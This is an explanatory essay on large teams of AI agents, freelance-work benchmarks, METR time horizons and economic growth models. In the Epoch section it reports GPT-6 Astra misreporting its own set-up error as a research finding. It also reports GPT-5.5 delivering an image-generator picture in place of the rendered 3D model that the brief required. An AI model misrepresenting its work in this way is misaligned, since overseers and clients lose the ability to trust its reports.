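One likely reason is the number of possible conversations. If every agent can message every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 28 pairs for eight agents, 496 for 32, and almost 50 million for 10,000. Wu and colleagues tried to limit this growth with a coordinator and specialised roles. Their design used about as many tokens as other frameworks and produced work of comparable quality, but it took longer.

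### About 950 agents and one DNA pattern

Some of the largest teams of 2026 were far bigger than those in these experiments. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in DNA, with repeats that resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system on which modern gene editing is based. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists" and that nobody yet knew what the new system does.

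A large team can search a database much faster than one agent because its agents can read different portions without waiting for one another, so p in Amdahl's formula is close to 1. If all the agents ran throughout, the search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent more than two years of working without a break.

It is less clear whether using more agents improved the science. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats "by eye". Having more agents made it more likely that one would look at the right stretch of DNA within a day, but the others may not have helped that agent recognise what it was looking at. Separating these two effects would require running the same search with fewer agents for longer.

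Several biologists thought the search was the easy part. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the agents had flagged a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew, not found a new DNA sequence. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that the real discovery comes from working out what such a system does, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. That work requires laboratory experiments, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones. In Amdahl's terms, the 950 agents cut the parallel part of the project to 21 hours but left the sequential part largely unchanged.

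Who found the pattern first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

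How much credit the team of agents deserves depends on how much guidance people gave it. If people told the agents roughly where to look, a much smaller team with the same hint might also have found the pattern. If the agents had only general directions, the breadth of their search matters more. The public evidence doesn't show which description is more accurate.

### About 10,000 agents and one proof

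OpenAI used a still larger team of agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not establish whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

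The work began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. They launched groups of agents on all the open ones, using an unreleased model still in training. Agents could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave some groups versions of the problem that required proving that flows stay smooth, and gave others versions that required proving a breakdown. A team can pursue opposite answers at the same time, instead of trying them in turn as a single agent would have to.

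The researchers also posed some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion). Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, they replaced the model with a further-trained version and used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received such ideas. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into the formal language Lean and checking it.

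Checking the agents' results matters as much as the number of agents. Thousands of attempts at a proof are useful if mathematicians can identify a correct one, and they can when the proofs are written in Lean, which software can check. Patterns in DNA have no equivalent test, so a search with thousands of agents may leave scientists with thousands of candidates to examine in the laboratory.

OpenAI's totals suggest that the agents worked alone most of the time. On Navier–Stokes they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. For 10,000 agents over 88 hours, that is about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour, with roughly 48,000 tokens of output for each message. These averages are rough because the number of agents changed during the run. Since 10,000 agents form almost 50 million possible pairs, each agent could have communicated directly with only a small fraction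 of the others, unless many of the messages went to large groups. The system seems to have avoided the excessive communication that Wu and colleagues warn about, although OpenAI does not explain how it routed the messages.

The cost was high for a piece of mathematics. OpenAI's executives said it was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems together. In a blog post that takes its title from OpenAI's, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that this much output would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at the same price. The true cost of the internal model is unknown.

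People chose the problem, wrote the prompts, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and decided when groups of agents should share ideas. In effect, they were part-time orchestrators. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the researchers to a bumble bee that carries information between groups (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credited the result to mathematicians at OpenAI.

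Two mathematicians outside the project, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, may also have influenced it. They had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August and solved a version of the Euler problem in which an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI later realised that the rumour of 1 September had been about them.

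Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. According to Willison's summary, OpenAI answered that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. In its own account, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI recognises that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and notes that its agents solved the unforced version and that the proofs differ significantly.

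Even if no data passed between them, the rumour led OpenAI to use a large amount of computing power on problems it might otherwise have left alone. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Without the decision to start searching, there would have been no proof that week, and the number of agents does not explain that decision.

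It is unclear how much using 10,000 agents contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. With this model, a group one-hundredth of the size could already solve Euler, another major open problem, in at most about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents running for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000. Navier–Stokes may be much harder, but the larger group also had the Euler solution, a better-trained model and ideas selected from other groups, any of which could have made the difference. The size of the group very probably shortened the search, since 880,000 hours is about a century for one agent, but the search may not have needed so many agents.

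OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group using the same total number of tokens, as Kim and colleagues made on a small scale. Giving 100 agents the final model, the Euler solution, the same hints and the same token total would show whether they could also find a proof. A group that small would need far longer to use 130 billion tokens, and the experiment would cost as much as the original.

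## How much paid work can agents now finish without help?

Most paid work ends in something a client has to review before accepting, such as a floor plan, a video or a report, whereas software can check a proof written in Lean. The most direct test of whether agents can do work that clients review is the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Agents attempt whole projects that professionals have already completed, and people compare the agents' work with the professionals'.

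### 240 freelance projects

To build the test in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from other sources and discarded unsuitable ones, leaving 240. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were much larger.

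Three evaluators read each project's brief, examine the agent's files and the professional's, and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. Mazeika and colleagues preferred an overall verdict to a detailed checklist because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

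The reported agreement between evaluators was 94.4%, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. It's more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every result marked as a success. Still, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so evaluators may have missed faults that only show up in use, such as a 3D model that can't be manufactured.

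In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total. They were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Agents did best at making sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. On other work they often failed in ways any client would notice. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the results they analysed, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or empty files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as eight seconds long instead of eight minutes.

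By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved this rate, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Early reports, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5's rate at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

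The difference between these figures is small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 240 projects, roughly five percentage points either way, but the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be chance. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still ranked Fable 5 first on 23 July. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so 15.8% probably understates what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

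The share of all remote work that these projects represent is harder to determine. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring; jobs that require a team, such as project management; and jobs whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Many of these would probably be difficult for agents. But the researchers also left out back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser, and agents are best at programming. The omissions could therefore bias the rate in either direction.

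### Bigger budgets and a second agent

Both the models and the test setup changed between October and July. In the original runs, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the new runs, the Center for AI Safety raised that limit and let agents work for up to 24 hours. It used the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool that let them operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing. The desktop had more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing.

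| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | Yes |

The critic is a second agent that reviews the worker agent's files in what the Center calls a worker-critic loop. It opens the files, takes screenshots, compares them with the brief and lists what a demanding client would object to. The worker then revises, and the two repeat the process until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center introduced the loop because workers tended to overrate their own work. It found that the critic improved the results and helped agents make good use of larger budgets, but it has not published a separate figure for the improvement.

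Fable 5's larger budget may not have given it an unfair advantage, because Anthropic charges more per token for Fable 5 and the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The budgets matter more for the claim that agents will do the work at lower cost. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 in attempts, more than the average freelancer's fee of $633. The actual cost was lower because many attempts ended below the limit, and a client could reduce it further by giving agents only the kinds of projects they do well.

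Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), cost(AI)) / Σ cost(H)

Here cost(H) is the professional's fee and cost(AI) is the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI result. If no agent succeeds, the project counts at the professional's fee. The formula therefore leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the time spent finding out that they failed. With a success rate of 16%, a client who tried an agent on every project could lose money even though autoflation showed a saving.

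### When 65% is a failing grade

Employees often have to work out what the job is, whereas a freelance brief contains nearly everything needed to do it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even high scores to show that agents could take over whole digital professions.

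Epoch AI, the research group that published that review, then tested agents on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

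In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). On average, their work met 65% of the requirements by which Epoch would judge an employee's work, but Epoch would still have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

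An agent can meet most of the requirements of every task and still finish none. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each. Its average score will be 65%, but it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Requirements also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, so the remaining 35% may be much harder than the first 65%.

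Some of the mistakes would also take a lot of work to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor would have to examine the set-up to discover this mistake, whereas anyone could see that a chart by Fable 5.1 was too cluttered. Work that is 65% right saves an employee time only if finding and fixing the rest takes less time than starting from scratch.

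Epoch's results are also compatible with a 15.8% automation rate on freelance projects. An agent that succeeds at 15.8% of tasks would fail all 11 tasks in a random set about 15% of the time. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that agents have mastered keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but it also means that the scores describe only the part of Epoch's work that agents still can't do.

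Agents do much better on narrower tasks. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web searches, on which models were already close to human performance in 2025. They regard this as evidence that AI can help people work, even if it can't complete a project alone.

### How long a task can an agent handle?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gives models tasks of many lengths, mostly in software engineering and research, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

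p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a five-hour horizon completes 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's, so a model may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

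According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes). The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It doubled faster in recent years, every 131 days from the start of 2023 and every 89 days from the start of 2024, though METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

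These tasks are too easy to measure the models of 2026 well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 times are estimates. Even in January, METR acknowledged that there were relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. METR cannot locate a model's horizon without enough tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the tests can show that its horizon is long but not whether it is 20 hours or 100.

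As a rough projection, a horizon that kept growing from 320 minutes would reach about 37 hours after a year at the slower of the two recent rates, and about 93 hours at the faster one. A set with so few tasks longer than a working day could not distinguish between these possibilities. METR said in January that it was working on harder evaluations. It also notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may take some time to measure a new model, or may skip it, because its capacity is limited. The lack of a published horizon does not suggest that a model is weak.

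A longer time horizon on programming tasks may also be weak evidence about other work. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the newer models did no worse on the longer ones, and perhaps slightly better. A time horizon makes no sense for such results, because if a model succeeds on about 16% of projects whatever their length, its success rate doesn't cross 50% at any length.

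This need not conflict with the idea that every extra step is another chance to fail, because the hours a person needs are a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs or how hard it finds them. The Center points out that agents finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. With only a few dozen successes for the best model, a modest effect of length might not show up in the data. The data do rule out the idea that agents can do any job shorter than a day.

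### AI companies automating their own work

AI companies use their agents more heavily than most firms do, and on the kind of work that best suits agents. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the coding instead of writing code line by line.

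The 90% figure is a share of code, not of the engineers' work. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, the agent's share is 90%, although it has replaced none of the engineer's typing. Similarly, 45 times as much code could be worth much less than 45 times as much to the company, because agents easily write long programs, including experiments that nobody would have bothered to code by hand. Neither number includes the time people spend deciding what to build or correcting what the agents wrote.

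Anthropic gave a broader measure of research in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is closer to what we want to know, because leading work includes making decisions about it. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and models are not yet dependable judges of AI work. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge reported success rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that were more than twice the true rates. If the ratings of Claude's work are too generous by a constant factor, the 26% figure is too high, but the growth since February is still real.

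Epoch AI has proposed a way for outsiders to examine such claims. Its researchers divided AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it. These ratings are also judgements, based on a literature review and brainstorming, but anyone can dispute them task by task, which is impossible with a single percentage. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate this research, but would claim that it could.

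### Better models or more agents?

Most of the measured progress seems to come from better models. METR's time horizon grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the software around the models explains little of that. When METR moved its tests to a different software framework, Opus 4.5's horizon on the same tasks fell from 289 to 270 minutes. GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, a proportionally larger change but still small compared with a 90-fold increase. This comparison does not show how much a large team of agents could have added.

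On the freelance projects, the best automation rate rose by 13.3 percentage points from October to July. By a rough estimate, less than half of that rise probably came from adding a critic to the worker, the simplest kind of team, and the critic's share could be much smaller. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, and both had a critic. If the critic helped both models equally and Fable 5's larger budget only made up for its higher price, those 7.5 points came from the better model. The remaining 5.8 points, from Manus to Opus 4.8, combine the effects of the critic, another improvement in models, the desktop tools and a higher spending limit.

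Still, a critic addresses a weakness that Mazeika and colleagues found in the first round, when many agents failed because they could not check their own work and fix their mistakes. How much a critic can help depends on what its own model can do. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was asked to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture rendered from it. It instead delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch the substitution, a critic would have had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry, but operating 3D software is among the skills current agents most lack.

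## Would such agents raise output across the whole economy?

A client saves money by getting an acceptable floor plan from an agent for less than an architect's fee. National output rises only if the architect then spends the freed time on other work that somebody wants. The size of the rise depends on how much of the economy's spending goes to work that agents make cheaper, and on how much the tasks agents still can't do slow everything else.

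### From cheaper tasks to national output

The simplest way to estimate the gain in output is to multiply the affected tasks' share of all costs by the average saving on those tasks. If the tasks make up 20% of costs and agents make them 40% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, and the same people and machines can produce about 8% more. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem. Economists record the gain as a rise in total factor productivity, the output that a given quantity of labour and capital yields.

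Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the rule to AI in a May 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used existing studies of which tasks AI could affect and how much it saved on them to calculate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

The figure is so small because it is the product of several fractions. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the rule with four of them:

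gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × productivity gain per task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do tasks that account for 20% of wages (the task scope) and that using it is worth the cost for a quarter of those tasks (the feasibility). Suppose also that AI saves a quarter of the labour on the tasks where it is used, and that labour is half of all costs. Output then rises by 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. If every number except labour's share of costs doubles, output rises by 5%.

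Economists who agree on the rule can therefore still disagree widely about the result. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Acemoglu's inputs also describe the AI of early 2024 at the latest, when METR's tests put the time horizon of the best models at only minutes.

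The 15.8% automation rate on freelance projects allows a rough updated estimate. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, assume that work that can be done remotely at a computer accounts for about a third of US output. If agents could finish 16% of that work at half the cost, the gain would be 0.33 × 0.16 × 0.5, or nearly 3%. That is probably too high for the agents the Center for AI Safety tested, because the calculation treats self-contained freelance briefs as typical of office work and leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking. The gain would also be one-off, because output would not keep growing faster unless agents kept taking over more work.

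### Weak links

The cost-share rule works well for modest savings but becomes misleading when some tasks get extremely cheap. Most products need many different tasks, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. Economists call the tasks that hold back the whole product weak links. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else on board worked.

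In the strict case, every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If agents make half of the work free, the people who did it can move to the other half, and output doubles. With 90% of the work free, everybody moves to the remaining 10% and output rises tenfold. This is Amdahl's law again, with unlimited agents and with costs in place of hours.

Real economies are less strict, since people can partly replace one thing with another. A university could send fewer researchers to conferences if video meetings became much better and cost nothing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one thing can replace another. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, and at σ = 1 or more no task is essential. But people can't move between tasks as freely as the strict case assumes. For example, an accountant can't start work as an electrician next week.

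Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if a share s of costs becomes free while the output of every other task stays as it was:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to four values of s. Each entry is a multiple of current output.

| What becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
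| All computer-based work, a third of costs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all costs | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% of all costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, an unlimited supply of free software would raise output by about 1%, and an unlimited supply of all computer-based work would raise it by less than 20%. But the formula assumes that the programmers and analysts whose work is automated contribute nothing afterwards. If all of them could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, automating computer-based work would raise output by nearly 80%. The real gain from automating this work should fall between 20% and 80%, and closer to 80% the more time people have to retrain.

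The choice of σ matters even more. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the gain from tenfold to a thousandfold. No economy yet has agents doing most of its office work, so nobody can measure σ under those conditions.

The history of computing suggests that weak links matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is far from 100 million times more productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. As calculation became nearly free, other things, such as deciding what to calculate, limited what people could get done.

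Past growth nonetheless depended heavily on automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the country would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the two economists asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a method they call a "heroic measurement". The loss also falls to 57% with a different value of σ. Still, the comparison supports a distinction between making a machine better at its present job, where weak links soon limit the gains, and giving machines jobs they could not do before.

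### The case for explosive growth

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as "flexible" capital, because the same agents could take over mental work in many occupations. Firms could not switch earlier machines to whichever task was holding up the rest, since a combine harvester, for example, can't do a farm's accounts. With agents, a firm could assign more copies to the task that holds up the rest, provided that agents can do it at all. A firm can also copy an improvement to all its agents at once, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, whereas it has to train employees one by one.

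Copying agents would also make growth depend less on population. Today a firm that doubles its machines usually needs more people to run them. If machines could do every task, doubling them would double output, and the economy could invest part of the extra output in more machines.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation alone would produce growth of only 3% a year. The model assumes that a fifth of output goes into new capital, that the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year, which gives 0.2/2.5 − 0.05 = 3%. If machines became twice as productive, growth would rise to 11%, and after another doubling to 27%.

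Research makes machines more productive, and agents can do some of that research. This creates a loop in which better machines raise output, a richer economy pays for more research, and the research yields better machines. Jones and Tonetti list several works, including some by the economist Anton Korinek with co-authors and one by Epoch AI, in which explosive growth is possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already shown this possibility in 2019, though they stressed that bottlenecks might prevent it.

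A simple equation from Jones and Tonetti's appendix shows how the loop can run away:

growth rate = g × X^(Φ − 1)

Here X is income relative to its starting level, g is the initial growth rate and Φ measures the strength of the feedback loop. In this equation, growth slows as income rises if Φ is below 1 and speeds up if Φ is above 1. When Φ is above 1, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years. For an economy in which all machines improve as fast as computers have, Jones and Tonetti estimate that Φ is 2.06 and g is 4.2%, which gives about 23 years. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means that growth would accelerate until something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of energy or land, limited it.

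Weak links slow this down. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, which starts in 2020, growth in the computer-like economy exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and the explosion comes shortly before 2060. If AI instead continues the past pattern of automation in American business, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the present trend. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even the computer-like case too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is "willing to imagine".

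Research also has weak links, and ideas seem to get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume, from earlier measurements, that each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research spending to keep ideas growing at the same rate. One reply is that a company can create eight times as many artificial researchers as soon as it has the computers to run them, while a university needs decades to train people. That reply seems right for mathematics, where about 10,000 agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof in days, but it is less convincing for biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory experiments.

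The low estimates leave out AI's effect on research, whatever its size. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for dismissing this effect in a single sentence, and argues that productivity growth could double just from more fields coming to rely on computing-heavy methods. The 0.66% is best read as an estimate of what AI adds by cutting the cost of existing tasks, and it could be accurate even if AI's total effect is much larger.

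The last few per cent of tasks are a harder problem for the view that growth will explode. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at those tasks. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Believers in fast growth can answer that robots will learn to rewire buildings, or that an economy that had automated the other 97% would be extremely rich anyway. Both answers are reasonable, but they require much more than agents that delegate to one another on computers. In these models, growth explodes only if machines can also do nearly all physical work.

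*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement over growth to how much weak links limit output. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these links, while someone who wants to do harm has to break only one, for instance by using a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system. If so, the dangers of very capable agents could arrive well before most of the wealth.

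### What delegation adds

A single agent can make a task cheaper, while agents that delegate can also do some of the coordination that managers do, which matters if managers are among the weak links.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models how this affects a manager's span of control, the number of workers or agents one supervisor can oversee reliably. Suppose each subordinate takes 10% of a manager's time, so the manager can oversee ten. If agents take over scheduling and progress reports, and only the decisions that need a person remain, each subordinate might take 2%, and the span would rise to 50. Better agents could not raise it further, because the limit is 1/f, where f is the share of the manager's time that these decisions require for each subordinate.

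The paper also cites evidence from more than 3,100 firms that public companies cut layers of management after adopting AI. This fits the model, although companies cut management for many reasons. One person could run an organisation of unlimited size only if f were zero, meaning that people handed over every decision. Delegation can therefore greatly ease the management bottleneck, but removing it completely means giving up the decisions that keep a person in charge.

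Managers coordinate work within a firm, while prices and contracts coordinate it between firms. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because relying on the market brings the costs of finding suppliers, bargaining with them and making sure they deliver. Economists call these transaction costs. They are one reason a university might employ a travel coordinator instead of leaving each researcher to deal with airlines and hotels.

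In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) noted in a talk on the same work that many transaction costs are labour costs, so AI might lower them radically. If a researcher whose time is worth $50 an hour spends two hours arranging $1,000 worth of travel, agents could save up to $100 of the $1,100 total, or 9%. The gain could be larger where the trouble of dealing with strangers had prevented a purchase, as when a small manufacturer never asks for quotes abroad.

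However, some of what an agent gains for its principal is somebody else's loss. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites preliminary studies suggesting that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If the hotel subagent gets $30 off a room, the university gains $30, the hotel loses $30, and national output doesn't change. Both may then pay for better agents just to keep up with each other, which would use computing power without increasing output.

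Cheap agents can also make markets work worse. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion and of sellers obscuring their prices. When enquiries are free to send, a hotel might receive a thousand for every booking, and it has a reason to hide its fees from rivals' agents.

Checking an agent's work also still takes effort. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a satisfied user who saved hours and got a good price but cannot tell whether the agent found the best offer or favoured a sponsored one. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that an organisation may have to defend a decision it bases on an agent's work, so comparing prices and contract terms leaves out part of the burden of buying that work elsewhere.

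Cheaper coordination could make firms smaller or larger. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that firms may shrink as agents make contracting easier, though the cost of moving records and systems to a new supplier would keep much of the work in-house. Hadfield and Koh suggest that firms may grow, because agents that keep improving with data lower a firm's costs as it expands, and cheaper coordination could help it enter many new markets. Output could rise either way, but customers would probably see less of the gain in markets with only a few large firms.

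### Adoption, profits and untested hypotheses

Agents can't raise national output much until many firms use them. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. "Using AI" can mean occasionally asking a chatbot a question, so the share of businesses with agents that delegate to one another is presumably much lower.

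McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The Census Bureau's lower figure for AI use is not directly comparable, because the Bureau surveyed a different group of companies.

A flat share is evidence against the expectation that better models would quickly bring profits to many more companies, but it is weaker evidence about output. The survey counts a company the same way whether AI raised its profit by 0.1% or by 20%, so the gains could have grown among companies that already had them. Competition can also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, which raises output but not profits. Even so, the adoption and profit figures look more like the early stages of a gain of a few per cent than the start of explosive growth.

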